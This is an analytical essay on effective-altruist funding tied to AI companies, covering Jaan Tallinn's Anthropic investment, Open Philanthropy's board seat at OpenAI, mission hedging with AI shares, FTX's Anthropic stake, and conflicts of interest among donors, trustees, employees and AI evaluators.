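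Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought the company in 2014. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast Manifold, he said that its co-founder Demis Hassabis had planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use the lead to make AI safer. He said this stopped working once OpenAI came along, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic therefore helped to undermine the plan of a company he had backed earlier, though OpenAI had already damaged that plan.

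He told Semafor that at the time he was glad to see a company focused on safety, but also thought, "this is proliferation". He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit he co-founded. He argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he felt would represent his worries.

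In 2023 the institute organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause new research for six months. Anthropic did not sign, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed and told Semafor that "Plan A failed", complaining that companies were worried in private but avoided public steps to address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was more careful than any other laboratory he had seen, and praised it for delaying Claude. But he was not sure that anyone should be doing such work, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

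Tallinn may still have influenced the company, even though it did not sign the letter. Private advice leaves few traces, and a company can listen to an investor without doing everything he wants. However, the letter is one of the few cases where outsiders know both what Tallinn wanted and what the company did, and he did not get his way.

By 2026 he had a higher opinion of Anthropic's conduct but claimed little credit for it. When Manifold's host asked whether he had helped persuade the company to hold back its Mythos model, he answered, "not directly". He said the board had grown, so each stakeholder had less of a voice, and events moved too fast to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He also didn't think he could make a company do something it did not want to do. He called the Mythos delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies would not regulate themselves.

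Tallinn does not clearly regret the investment. In the online exchange he wrote that it did not seem obvious that the world would be better if he had declined, though a difference might still emerge. He told Manifold that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that he can be much surer of having an effect than of whether it is good or bad. He has shifted from lobbying legislators, which had made little progress with the American government, to building public demand for rules.

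At least one other person who worried about AI turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he feared becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn admitted that the concern about signalling approval had made him hesitate too. He also accepted that critics had a fair objection if the question was what policy everyone in his position should follow, rather than what difference one investor makes.

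Later investors have even less influence. A donor who buys Anthropic's listed stock cannot outvote the founders on key matters. Where shareholder votes do matter, the ability to put a proposal to a vote is no reason to hold millions of dollars' worth of shares, because a small stake may be enough. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) describes American rules that allowed anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year to submit a proposal to the other shareholders.

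### The grant that came with a board seat

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, sought influence over OpenAI without buying shares. In March 2017 it announced a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

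Open Philanthropy (2017) justified its grant to OpenAI more by the partnership than by what OpenAI would do with the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage early work on policy problems and research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The funder also expected to learn about the field, meet its leading researchers and make safety work more respectable. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

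That was a good forecast of OpenAI's importance, but it is much harder to tell whether the board seat helped. Open Philanthropy planned to decide on renewal by asking whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping. Supporters have given outsiders little evidence of the seat's effect. One recalled hearing of positive changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret. Another said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to prove what any one director changed.

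Critics also disagree about what OpenAI gained. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the money meant little to OpenAI and that the real benefit was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement was probably valuable because Open Philanthropy was known for worrying about AI risk. But the money looks more important in hindsight, since the $30 million grant was more than a fifth of what OpenAI raised as a nonprofit.

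A defender who reviewed messages from the time and spoke to Karnofsky thinks OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant. It might have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its other backers might have given more. A critic replied that research is unpredictable, so more money buys more chances of a breakthrough. He compared it to paying $1 million per draw from an urn in which one ball in 100 wins. On those invented odds, taking OpenAI from 105 draws to 135 would have raised its chance of at least one breakthrough from 65% to 74%. The grant would have changed nothing, however, if someone else had filled the gap, as the defender suggests other backers might have.

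The board seat may have achieved something while OpenAI was small, but its power was limited. Investors and staff reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, and a single director would have had even less chance of imposing a safety measure they opposed.

### More money when AI moves fast

Roth Tran offers a reason to own shares that doesn't depend on influencing the company. She calls it mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value in the situations where the donor's cause most needs money. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy extra tobacco shares. The shares should rise if smoking increases, which is when the foundation has more smokers to help. The foundation would have less money if smoking declined, but it would also need less.

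In her model, chance determines both the return on each investment and the amount of harmful activity, and the foundation then spends everything it has on reducing the harm. For each dollar moved from investment k to investment j, the expected good changes by:

Cov(V, rⱼ − rₖ) + E(V) × E(rⱼ − rₖ)

V is the good that one extra dollar does, r is the return on an investment, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The second term measures which investment pays more on average. The covariance term, Cov, is the value of the hedge, and it is positive if investment j tends to beat investment k when an extra dollar does the most good.

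Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly, and a donor can buy AI shares that will return $250 in the fast case and $50 in the slow case. An index fund, which holds shares from across the market, will return $150 either way, so both investments return $150 on average. Suppose also that a dollar spent on AI safety does 2 units of good in the fast case and 1 in the slow case. The AI shares then produce an expected 275 units of good (½ × 250 × 2 + ½ × 50 × 1), and the index fund 225. Because the average returns are equal, the difference of 50 is entirely the covariance between the AI shares' return and the good a dollar does.

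A dollar spent on AI safety could be worth twice as much when AI advances fast if spending removes a fixed proportion of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk of an AI catastrophe. If that is true at any level of risk, and the risk is 20% when AI advances fast and 10% when it advances slowly, $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points in the fast case and 0.1 in the slow case.

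But if other donors also own AI shares and grow rich in the fast case, they will fund the best projects first. Suppose each doubling of total funding removes the same proportion of the risk. An extra dollar then does 1/2.5 as much good when others give 2.5 times as much. Even with twice the risk, a dollar's value in the fast case falls from 2 to 0.8, and the index fund does more good, 135 to 125.

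The table also shows what happens if AI shares follow AI progress only loosely, with a correlation of 0.3. (A correlation of 1 means that they always move together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

| Good done by a safety dollar in the fast case (1 in the slow case) | AI shares that follow AI progress perfectly | AI shares with a correlation of 0.3 | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 275 | 240 | 225 |
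| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 132 | 135 |

If AI shares and other investments have equal average returns, AI shares are better only if a dollar spent on AI safety does more good when AI progress is fast than when it is slow. If fast progress doubles the risk, other donors must give less than twice as much in the fast case as in the slow one. That looks doubtful in 2026, because even a tenth of the Anthropic founders' pledge would far exceed current giving to AI safety, and the pledge's value rises with the company's share price.

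The case for owning AI shares may differ for a donor with unusual priorities. Some effective altruists expect Anthropic's shareholders to fund uncontroversial technical research and very little campaigning for a pause in AI development. If they are right, a donor who wants to fund such campaigns will have less competition from other donors, even when AI shares are booming.

### Whether AI shares are a good hedge

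The most detailed criticism from within effective altruism is *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay that uses forecasts from April 2022. It compares an AI hedge with a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The hedge did worse under most of the assumptions tested.

Weak correlation was a large part of the problem. The essay estimates that a simple portfolio of AI-related shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with improvements in AI test scores, barely above the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. Across all industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was only 0.21, and it fell to nearly zero once market-wide movements were removed.

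In the worked example, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the hedge's advantage from 50 units to 15. An index fund that returned $160 instead of $150 would eliminate the remaining 15. The example also favors the shares by ignoring the diminishing returns to the donor's own giving in a boom.

These estimates are old, and better hedges now exist. In 2022 AI was a small part of Google's business and few listed companies worked only on AI, whereas a donor can now buy Anthropic shares. But the share price in Anthropic's first weeks on the market does not suggest a close link with AI progress. It rose 65% in the eight days after its November low, and AI cannot have advanced nearly that much in that time. The hedge could also fail if a rival made the next great advance, or if an alarming accident pushed AI shares down just when safety work became more urgent.

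People also disagree about a more basic question, whether money is worth more when AI progresses quickly. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. Finding a good idea now matters less if powerful AI is far off, because somebody else will probably find it later. Each idea therefore counts for more when AI is close, which favours hedging. But fast progress also leaves invested money less time to grow, and in a version of the model built around this, no reasonable set of numbers favoured hedging. Fast progress might also make researchers so unlikely to finish in time that extra money does less good. The essay states that its assumptions about the value of money have no strong justification.

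Donors sometimes confuse hedging with betting that the market underestimates AI. Someone who expects AI shares to beat the market can buy them for profit, whether or not a dollar would be worth more to them if AI advances quickly. That is an ordinary investment judgement and could be wrong. A hedger would hold the shares even without expecting them to beat the market.

Hedging also works only if buying the shares does not make the problem worse, as Roth Tran assumes in the basic version of her model. This is plausible for shares bought on a stock exchange, but much less so for a start-up's first funding round. Displacement requires capital to be scarce, whereas hedging works best when capital is so plentiful that the donor's money makes no difference to the company. Tallinn has used parts of both arguments. He defends his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety partly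 by arguing that his philanthropy is needed more if AI progresses faster.

Some effective altruists reject mission hedging entirely. One compares it to climate donors buying oil companies and urges AI safety donors to sell their AI shares. Roth Tran argues that oil shares may be exactly what a climate foundation needs, but she told the American Economic Association that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". Selling may still suit an institution such as a university, whose mission is not tied to one problem.

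### When to sell

For many AI donors, the practical question is how long to keep shares they already own. The person who made the informal estimate of AI safety giving in 2026 argues that such donors have far too much of their wealth in Anthropic and should sell most of their shares as soon as they can. If Anthropic succeeds, money will probably be worth less to the cause because so many other donors will have it.

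The same estimator expects more than $100 billion to become available for AI safety, and thinks funding nonprofits until AI far exceeds human ability would take only about $7 billion in today's money. That suggests an extra dollar for safety will soon do much less good. But the estimator also believes that, once AI does most AI research, donors could usefully spend tens of billions on computing power for safety work. If so, keeping a large fortune invested would still make sense, though not necessarily in one company. The estimator suggests very aggressive investing could multiply a donor's share of world wealth by 400, but calls that figure unstable. Others reply that the funds with the best recent returns could not absorb that much money and are unlikely to repeat those returns.

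A fall in AI shares could hurt many safety groups at once, because their donors own similar assets. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia lost about 60% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. A donor relying on those shares to fund a response to ChatGPT would have had less money when the response began.

Shares are also useless to a charity if the donor cannot sell them in time. Tallinn has said that this limits his giving and that his policy does not work well if powerful AI arrives very soon. In the worked example with a perfect correlation, the AI shares lose their advantage if the donor has more than a one-in-five chance of being unable to sell in time in the fast case. The listing has reduced this problem for Anthropic's shareholders, although many employees still cannot sell most of their shares.

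A donor might still wait because selling early gives up any later growth, and because a fund can waste money if it spends faster than it can find good projects. But a donor can sell without spending everything at once, by moving the money into an index fund and making grants over several years. For someone whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic, the evidence favours selling a large part of that stake and spending the proceeds this way.

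### FTX's shares in Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic was the largest made with effective altruists' money in the company's early years, and it turned out very badly for the cause. According to Stelzer's *Jailed crypto kingpin SBF invested $500m in AI startup Anthropic*, FTX invested about $500 million in April 2022, using its customers' money. The shares carried no votes, so they gave no formal influence over the company.

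Bankman-Fried was funding both work on extremely powerful AI and research into keeping it safe, as Kahn (2022) pointed out when FTX collapsed. FTX and its associates had given or promised just over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations, and all but about $30 million of it went to Anthropic.

The FTX Future Fund, which made many of the grants, opened only in February 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that its leaders resigned that November, the night before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned grantees that they would probably not receive the promised money. Some university researchers lost expected funding, while others tried to return grants without waiting to be ordered to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. FTX's new managers also tried to recover past donations, and Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* on an attempt involving $6.5 million.

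FTX, not Bankman-Fried personally, owned the stake of about 8% in Anthropic (Crowdfund Insider, 2026), and FTX's managers sold it during the bankruptcy. By September 2025 it would have been worth $15 billion, on Stelzer's figures. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, so an 8% stake would have been worth about $30 billion even if no new shares had diluted it, less than half the $70 billion figure that spread on social media early that year.

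AI had advanced quickly and the shares had gained enormously, as a mission hedger would have hoped. But FTX had sold them by then, so the later gains went to the buyers. The researchers the Future Fund had promised to support had to look for money elsewhere.

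## What a conflict of interest is, and which donors have one

Jaan Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because of a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, but he kept his Anthropic shares. A critic could say that the shares already gave him a conflict. That depends on what the term means, and people who argue about AI money use it for anything from owning a few shares to taking a bribe.

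### A duty, an interest and a risk

The most widely used definitions come from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors who test and prescribe their products. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, proposed one in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a 1993 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. He defined a conflict as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have too much influence on a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, kept most of this definition in its 2009 report on conflicts of interest in medicine, but defined a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of such influence.

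By this definition, a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict if she can prescribe its drugs, even if she never writes a bad prescription. Thompson saw nothing wrong with most secondary interests, since doctors need an income and care about their families. He wanted rules about situations because outsiders can rarely see a person's motives, and the doctor may not see her own clearly either.

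For Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, a conflict of interest also requires a relationship in which somebody relies on a person to exercise judgement on their behalf. That person has a conflict when she has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. This excludes work that needs no judgement, such as adding up a column of figures, and people who are deciding only for themselves.

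Some conflicts are much worse than others. Thompson and the Institute of Medicine both assess a conflict by how likely the interest is to affect a judgement and how much harm would result. Influence is more likely when the interest is large, the relationship is long or close, and the person has a lot of discretion. The harm is worse when the decision affects many people and nobody reviews it. Donors who believe AI could cause human extinction should therefore worry about smaller interests than a museum's donors would, because on their view a bad judgement could do far more harm.

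These definitions don't fit donors well. A doctor has a duty to her patients, but a donor is spending her own money and can give it to any cause she likes. She takes on a similar duty when she accepts a role in which others rely on her, for example by joining a foundation's board, choosing grants for other donors or advising lawmakers as an independent expert. Effective altruists who publicly promise to give where money does the most good arguably take on a weaker duty too, because other people copy their choices.

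### Other charges that go by the same name

Critics often combine a conflict of interest with other accusations. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass published a long post about the money behind METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post drew nearly 5 million views and reminded several readers of Sam Bankman-Fried. Protos had not checked Bass's claims, and pointed out that nobody was accusing Dario Amodei of secretly stealing customers' deposits. Bankman-Fried committed fraud, whereas Bass was complaining about who funds whom. Even if Bass is right about every payment, he has shown at most a conflict of interest until somebody finds a review that came out wrong.

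The table separates the charges by what a critic would have to show and what would put the matter right.

| Charge | What a critic has to show | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | A duty to others and an interest that could distort it; no bad decision is needed | Separating the person from the interest or from the decision |
| Bias | Judgements that differ from those of disinterested people in similar cases | Correcting the judgement |
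| Corruption | A decision traded for a benefit, or an office misused for gain | Punishment, and reversing the decision |
| Hypocrisy | Conduct that breaks a standard the person preaches | Changing the conduct or dropping the claim |
| Complicity | A knowing contribution to somebody else's wrongdoing | Ending the contribution and repairing the harm |
| Tainted money | A wrong in how the donor got the money | Refusing or returning it, or accepting it without honouring the donor |

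A founder who warns that AI could kill everyone and then builds it is not a hypocrite if he sincerely believes that AI is coming regardless and that a careful company should lead. Even if he is a hypocrite, his warning can be true, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes.

A donor can also be complicit without having a conflict of interest, and vice versa. Suppose an early investor in an AI company gives away all his shares. He no longer has a financial interest in the company, but he is still complicit if his money helped start a dangerous race. Someone who inherits shares in the company has contributed nothing to the race, but she would have a conflict if she joined a panel that funds AI safety research.

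### Tainted money and offsetting

The phrase "tainted money" became famous in 1905, when John D. Rockefeller gave $100,000 to the foreign missions of the Congregational churches. Washington Gladden, a prominent minister, protested that Rockefeller had built his oil fortune by dishonest means. The mission board, whose officers turned out to have asked for the gift, kept it.

People who favour accepting such money usually argue that refusing a gift leaves it with the donor, when it could feed or teach somebody. Opponents reply that the donor gains respectability and that the charity may come to depend on him. The worry about dependence concerns a conflict of interest, and it would arise even if the donor had earned all his money honourably.

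A malaria charity that accepts Anthropic shares may face the objection that the money is tainted, but it has no conflict of interest over AI, because nobody relies on it to judge AI companies. An institute that assesses AI laws does have a conflict if it depends on gifts from Anthropic's shareholders, even if the company has never done anything wrong. Refusing the money would answer both objections. Adding other funders could also address the institute's conflict, but it would not address the objection to the malaria charity's money.

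FTX's grants were clearly tainted, because much of the money belonged to customers. Anthropic's shareholders own their shares lawfully, so whether those shares are tainted depends on whether building frontier AI is wrong. That in turn depends on the arguments about inevitability, leadership and acceleration. Someone who thinks careful developers make the world safer has no reason to consider the shares tainted.

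Donors who do accept some blame might hope to offset it. In his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill defends paying to offset carbon emissions but rejects offsetting meat-eating. He argues that if a traveller prevents as much carbon dioxide as her flight emits, her flight never harms anyone. But someone who eats meat and donates to an animal charity changes which animals suffer, which he compares to committing adultery and then offsetting it.

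Offsetting extinction risk is like offsetting carbon emissions. If a founder's company adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and her gifts remove 0.1 points over the same period, everyone faces the same risk as before. Other harms from AI fall on particular people, and a grant for safety research does not compensate a translator who loses her job.

Carbon offsets also have a unit that people can at least try to measure. Estimates of what $1 billion of safety spending achieves imply that removing one percentage point of extinction risk could cost anywhere from about $7 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody has measured how much danger any company has added. A founder who calculates how much she must give to offset her company's harm has an obvious reason to choose a low estimate of the harm and a high estimate of what her gifts achieve.

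### Investors who keep the gains

An investor who owns $10 million of Anthropic shares and plans to keep any profit would lose $1 million if a law cut the share price by 10%. If she votes against politicians who support the law, she is looking after her own interests, which voters are allowed to do. On Davis's account, she has no conflict of interest, because nobody has asked her to judge the law on their behalf.

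She would have a conflict of interest if she joined a panel that decides which AI policy groups receive grants. She would also have one if she wrote a newspaper article about the law and presented herself as a neutral expert, since readers would give her opinion more weight than they would give a shareholder's.

Tallinn's shares gave him a conflict at the Future of Life Institute. He owed the institute his honest judgement about AI policy, and some of the policies it might support could cost him money. A seat on Anthropic's board would have added a second conflict, which selling his shares would not have removed, because directors have to serve their company and the two organisations disagreed about a pause.

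The institute later organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which might well have reduced the value of Tallinn's investment if the laboratories had agreed. This is good evidence that his shares did not control the institute's position, but he could still have had a conflict of interest, because a conflict can exist without affecting a decision.

### The Moskovitz and Tuna shares

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Tuna said they wanted any "significant financial return" to go back into philanthropy, and wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns shares in OpenAI.

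Estimates of the stake's size vary a lot. Forbes valued it at $500 million in mid-November 2025, and Protos reports that Forbes later put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. At that valuation, a 0.8% stake would be worth $7.7 billion, and a rule that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the charity about $770 million.

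The true figure is probably lower. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. If Forbes used that valuation to estimate the stake at $500 million, the stake was about 0.27% of the company. Ignoring any new shares issued since then, it would have been worth $2.6 billion in May 2026, and the same rule would have cost the charity about $260 million.

| | From Forbes's estimate of $500 million | At Forbes's upper limit of 0.8% |
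|---|---|---|
| Value at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation | $2.6 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Loss if a rule cuts that value by 10% | $260 million | $770 million |
| Malaria deaths the lost money could prevent, at $5,500 each | about 48,000 | about 140,000 |

The gift removed Moskovitz and Tuna's direct financial interest in those shares, because neither would personally lose any of this money. But someone at the charity still has to decide what to think about AI rules. A participant in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an online discussion among effective altruists, wrote that the donation addressed the couple's own conflict but might create one for whoever received the shares.

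The charity's interest may be even harder to resist than a private investor's. Someone who opposes a safety law to protect his own fortune probably knows he should distrust himself. A trustee who opposes it because the charity would have less money for malaria nets may think of the bottom row of the table and feel that she is only doing her job.

She would be partly right. A charity exists to do good, so it can reasonably take into account the loss of money it would have spent well. Suppose it cares only about extinction risk and, as in the earlier example, $1 billion of spending reduces that risk by 0.01 percentage points. Losing $770 million would then prevent it from cutting the risk by 0.0077 percentage points, or about one in 13,000. It should support any rule that reduces the risk by more than that.

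But nobody can measure an effect that small. One trustee might guess that a rule would cut the risk by 0.01 points and support it, while another might guess 0.005 and oppose it. The charity's financial interest could affect the guess even if its trustees weigh the two sides fairly afterwards. Giving up personal profit therefore moves part of the conflict to the institution.

How much this matters depends on who holds the shares and what else the holder does, and public accounts leave that unclear. Forbes did not name the nonprofit. Protos quotes Moskovitz as saying that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has written that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing. The filing lists hundreds of public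 stocks by name but groups private investments into general categories, so readers cannot tell whether Good Ventures owns part of Anthropic.

These statements can all be true if Good Ventures or a related foundation holds the stake. In that case Berger's answer is accurate but incomplete, because Good Ventures supplies much of the money that Coefficient directs, and Tuna chairs Coefficient. A fall in Anthropic's value could leave Coefficient with less to give even though it has never owned a share. If a separate charity with its own trustees holds the stake and spends only on global health, the connection to AI policy is much weaker.

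The couple also has much more money outside Anthropic. Forbes India gives Moskovitz's personal fortune as $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion in Good Ventures. Added to that $21 billion, a stake worth $7.7 billion would be about 27% of the total, and one worth $2.6 billion about 11%. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would then reduce the total they have to give by between 1% and 3%. Most people in that position would notice the loss, but it would not threaten the foundation's work.

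### A grantmaker with family at an AI company

Holden Karnofsky's case shows that a secondary interest does not have to begin with money. When Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

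This case meets every part of the definition. Karnofsky owed Open Philanthropy his judgement about whether the grant was a good use of its money, and he was close to people who worked for OpenAI, the recipient. He also had a lot of discretion, since he ran Open Philanthropy and would oversee the grant from OpenAI's board. The note let readers judge the relationships, but it did not change his part in the decision.

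The interest later also became financial. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, joined OpenAI in 2018 and later co-founded Anthropic. In a 2023 essay on what AI companies could do to reduce risk, he disclosed that she worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and had equity in both. His household had a growing stake in the AI industry while he was still helping to lead Open Philanthropy, which was trying to reduce that industry's dangers.

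Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Leaving ended his grantmaking role and the conflict of interest that came with it. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on safety strategy. The company did not announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025) after he updated his LinkedIn profile. The job made his position clearer to outsiders, who could now read his arguments as those of an Anthropic employee.

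Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Daniela Amodei held 241,408,940 ordinary shares, including some stock options, at the end of September 2026. At the listing price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion. If she keeps the founders' pledge to give away 80%, she will still have about $4 billion. A 10% fall from the listing price would reduce the amount she keeps by $400 million and her planned gifts by $1.6 billion.

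Transformer reports that Karnofsky also led the development of version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version dropped the company's promise to pause. Governments and customers rely on the policy as a statement of how Anthropic will limit itself, and a long pause could cost Karnofsky's family a lot of money. He therefore had a conflict of interest, though so did every other employee who worked on the policy and owned shares.

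None of this shows that money or marriage changed his mind. He argued in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, for putting AI risk first, and some people with no shares in any AI company also argue against stopping alone. But somebody protecting the family fortune would also have dropped the promise. Outsiders can't tell from the decision which explanation is right, which is why Thompson wanted rules that don't depend on judging people's motives.

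Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to avoid this kind of conflict. It can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trustees have a duty to judge how the company balances profit against its public mission, and they should not gain when its value rises. But a trustee who owns no shares may still have a conflict. If she also ran a charity, she could hope for gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff, which would give her a reason to stay on good terms with the people she is supposed to check.

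### Employees who recommend grants

An early Anthropic engineer with $10 million in shares might put $2 million of them into a donor-advised fund. She can't take the gift back, and the company's three-for-one match brings the total for charity to $8 million. She still owns the other $8 million in shares and depends on Anthropic for her salary.

Suppose she is thinking of recommending a grant to a group that campaigns for a halt to AI training. If a halt cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $800,000. Her fund would lose another $800,000 if it had received the match and not yet sold the shares. The grant would therefore work against both her own wealth and her future giving.

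She may also have voting power in the company to protect. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the special voting shares Anthropic gives its employees disappear if the holder joins a rival. An engineer who earned votes by pledging a lot would lose them if she moved to a competitor.

Even so, she would not clearly betray anyone's trust by choosing malaria nets over the campaign. The fund's provider makes the final decision, and she only advises on money that used to be hers. Her interest may well influence her, but under Davis's strict definition it is a conflict only if someone else relies on her advice, for instance if she also recommends grants for colleagues too busy to do it themselves.

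The conflict is much clearer for some of the organisations that receive her gifts. Anthropic's policy recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and that these reviewers have no financial interest in the company they are reviewing. According to Transformer, Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees have many friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might do such reviews. A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares and take no money from the company, yet depend on donations from people whose wealth is tied to it. The public would be relying on that reviewer's judgement, so this meets the definition of a conflict of interest.

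### Charities that hope for gifts

A charity can have a conflict of interest over a donation it only expects to receive. Many nonprofits are preparing for large donations from AI companies' founders and staff. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is more than 20 times what all donors are thought to be giving to AI safety in 2026.

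The hope is harmless for most of these charities. The philosopher Peter Singer told WFTV that the new money was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to make a difference to extreme poverty. A group that sends cash to poor families can safely hope for a share of it, because the group makes no judgements about AI that the hope could distort.

An organisation that judges AI companies can have a conflict of interest if it seeks donations from their employees. Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, which Transformer describes as a tempting option for newly rich employees with little free time. Coefficient also decides which AI safety groups to fund, and provides much of their money. The prospect of donations could give it a reason to keep Anthropic's staff happy even if Good Ventures sold every Anthropic share it might own.

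The participant who brought up the couple's donated shares described how this might work. People might stop writing in favour of a pause because they don't want to annoy future donors. Advisers might stop recommending groups that campaign for one, even to clients with no connection to AI. If those clients funded a group's campaigns, an Anthropic donor who supported its other work might feel that his money was indirectly helping the campaigns.

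Another participant in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* described feeling this pressure after talking to Bankman-Fried. Even after FTX collapsed and Bankman-Fried had no money left to give, the participant was reluctant to insult him in case he one day regained his influence. This is one person's memory.

A sceptic in the same discussion called the expected flood of money wishful thinking. He noted that Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna had managed their own giving, and thought a careful Anthropic billionaire would probably do the same instead of handing money to the movement. If he is right, many charities are adjusting their behaviour for gifts that will never come. The hope of a gift could still distort their judgement, and this influence is very hard for outsiders to spot because there is no payment to disclose.

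A few charities already own Anthropic shares, and Rijo reports that two of them have permanently given their votes to Dario Amodei. These two still gain or lose with the share price, but they can't use those votes to push for more caution.

### Exaggerating the danger or sparing the company

Critics accuse donors with AI money and the groups they fund of two biases. The first is exaggerating the danger, because technology that might end the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable. The second is being too lenient toward the company whose shares the donors own. Bass accuses Moskovitz's network of both. According to Protos, he claims that the network funds journalism that spreads "AI doom" and so raises Anthropic's value, and that it also funds the evaluator behind reviews he considers suspiciously kind.

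Someone could both exaggerate the danger of AI and spare Anthropic, by arguing that AI is terribly dangerous and that Anthropic is the only company careful enough to build it. But the two accusations need separate evidence, and the financial motive for sparing the company is much clearer. A damaging review could scare off customers or lead to a costly rule, while talk of extinction might impress investors but also gives lawmakers a reason to restrict the product.

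Around 2015, Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute to reduce AI risk. This was long before they owned any of Anthropic, which is evidence against the claim that money created their fears. Owning shares might have made it harder for them to change their minds, but wanting the shares to rise would more naturally lead them to decide that AI was safer than they had feared.

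Anthropic wrote its prospectus to sell shares, so if warnings of doom attracted investors, they should be prominent there. thezvi, who wants AI companies to take extinction more seriously, found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. The prospectus does have a long list of risk factors, but companies include such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list doesn't show that warnings attract investors.

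Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the other accusation. She has said publicly that Coefficient Giving does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. Coefficient could have other reasons, such as doubting that her campaigns work, and Elmore has her own interest because she heads a group it doesn't fund. One refusal can't show which explanation is right. Her accusation would have stronger support if Coefficient regularly turned down groups that want binding limits on AI companies while funding equally promising groups that don't.

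The couple's holdings suggest another test. They have a connection to Anthropic's shares but own no part of OpenAI, so a financial bias should make the groups they fund treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI when the two companies do similar things. A bias towards exaggeration would instead make those groups rate the danger from every company's models higher than equally expert people without such funding do.

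Critics need to choose between these predictions before they see the results. Otherwise they can treat a harsh report on Claude as proof that the reviewers are spreading fear and a mild one as proof that they are protecting their funders, so no report could count in the reviewers' favour.

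## What funding does to findings

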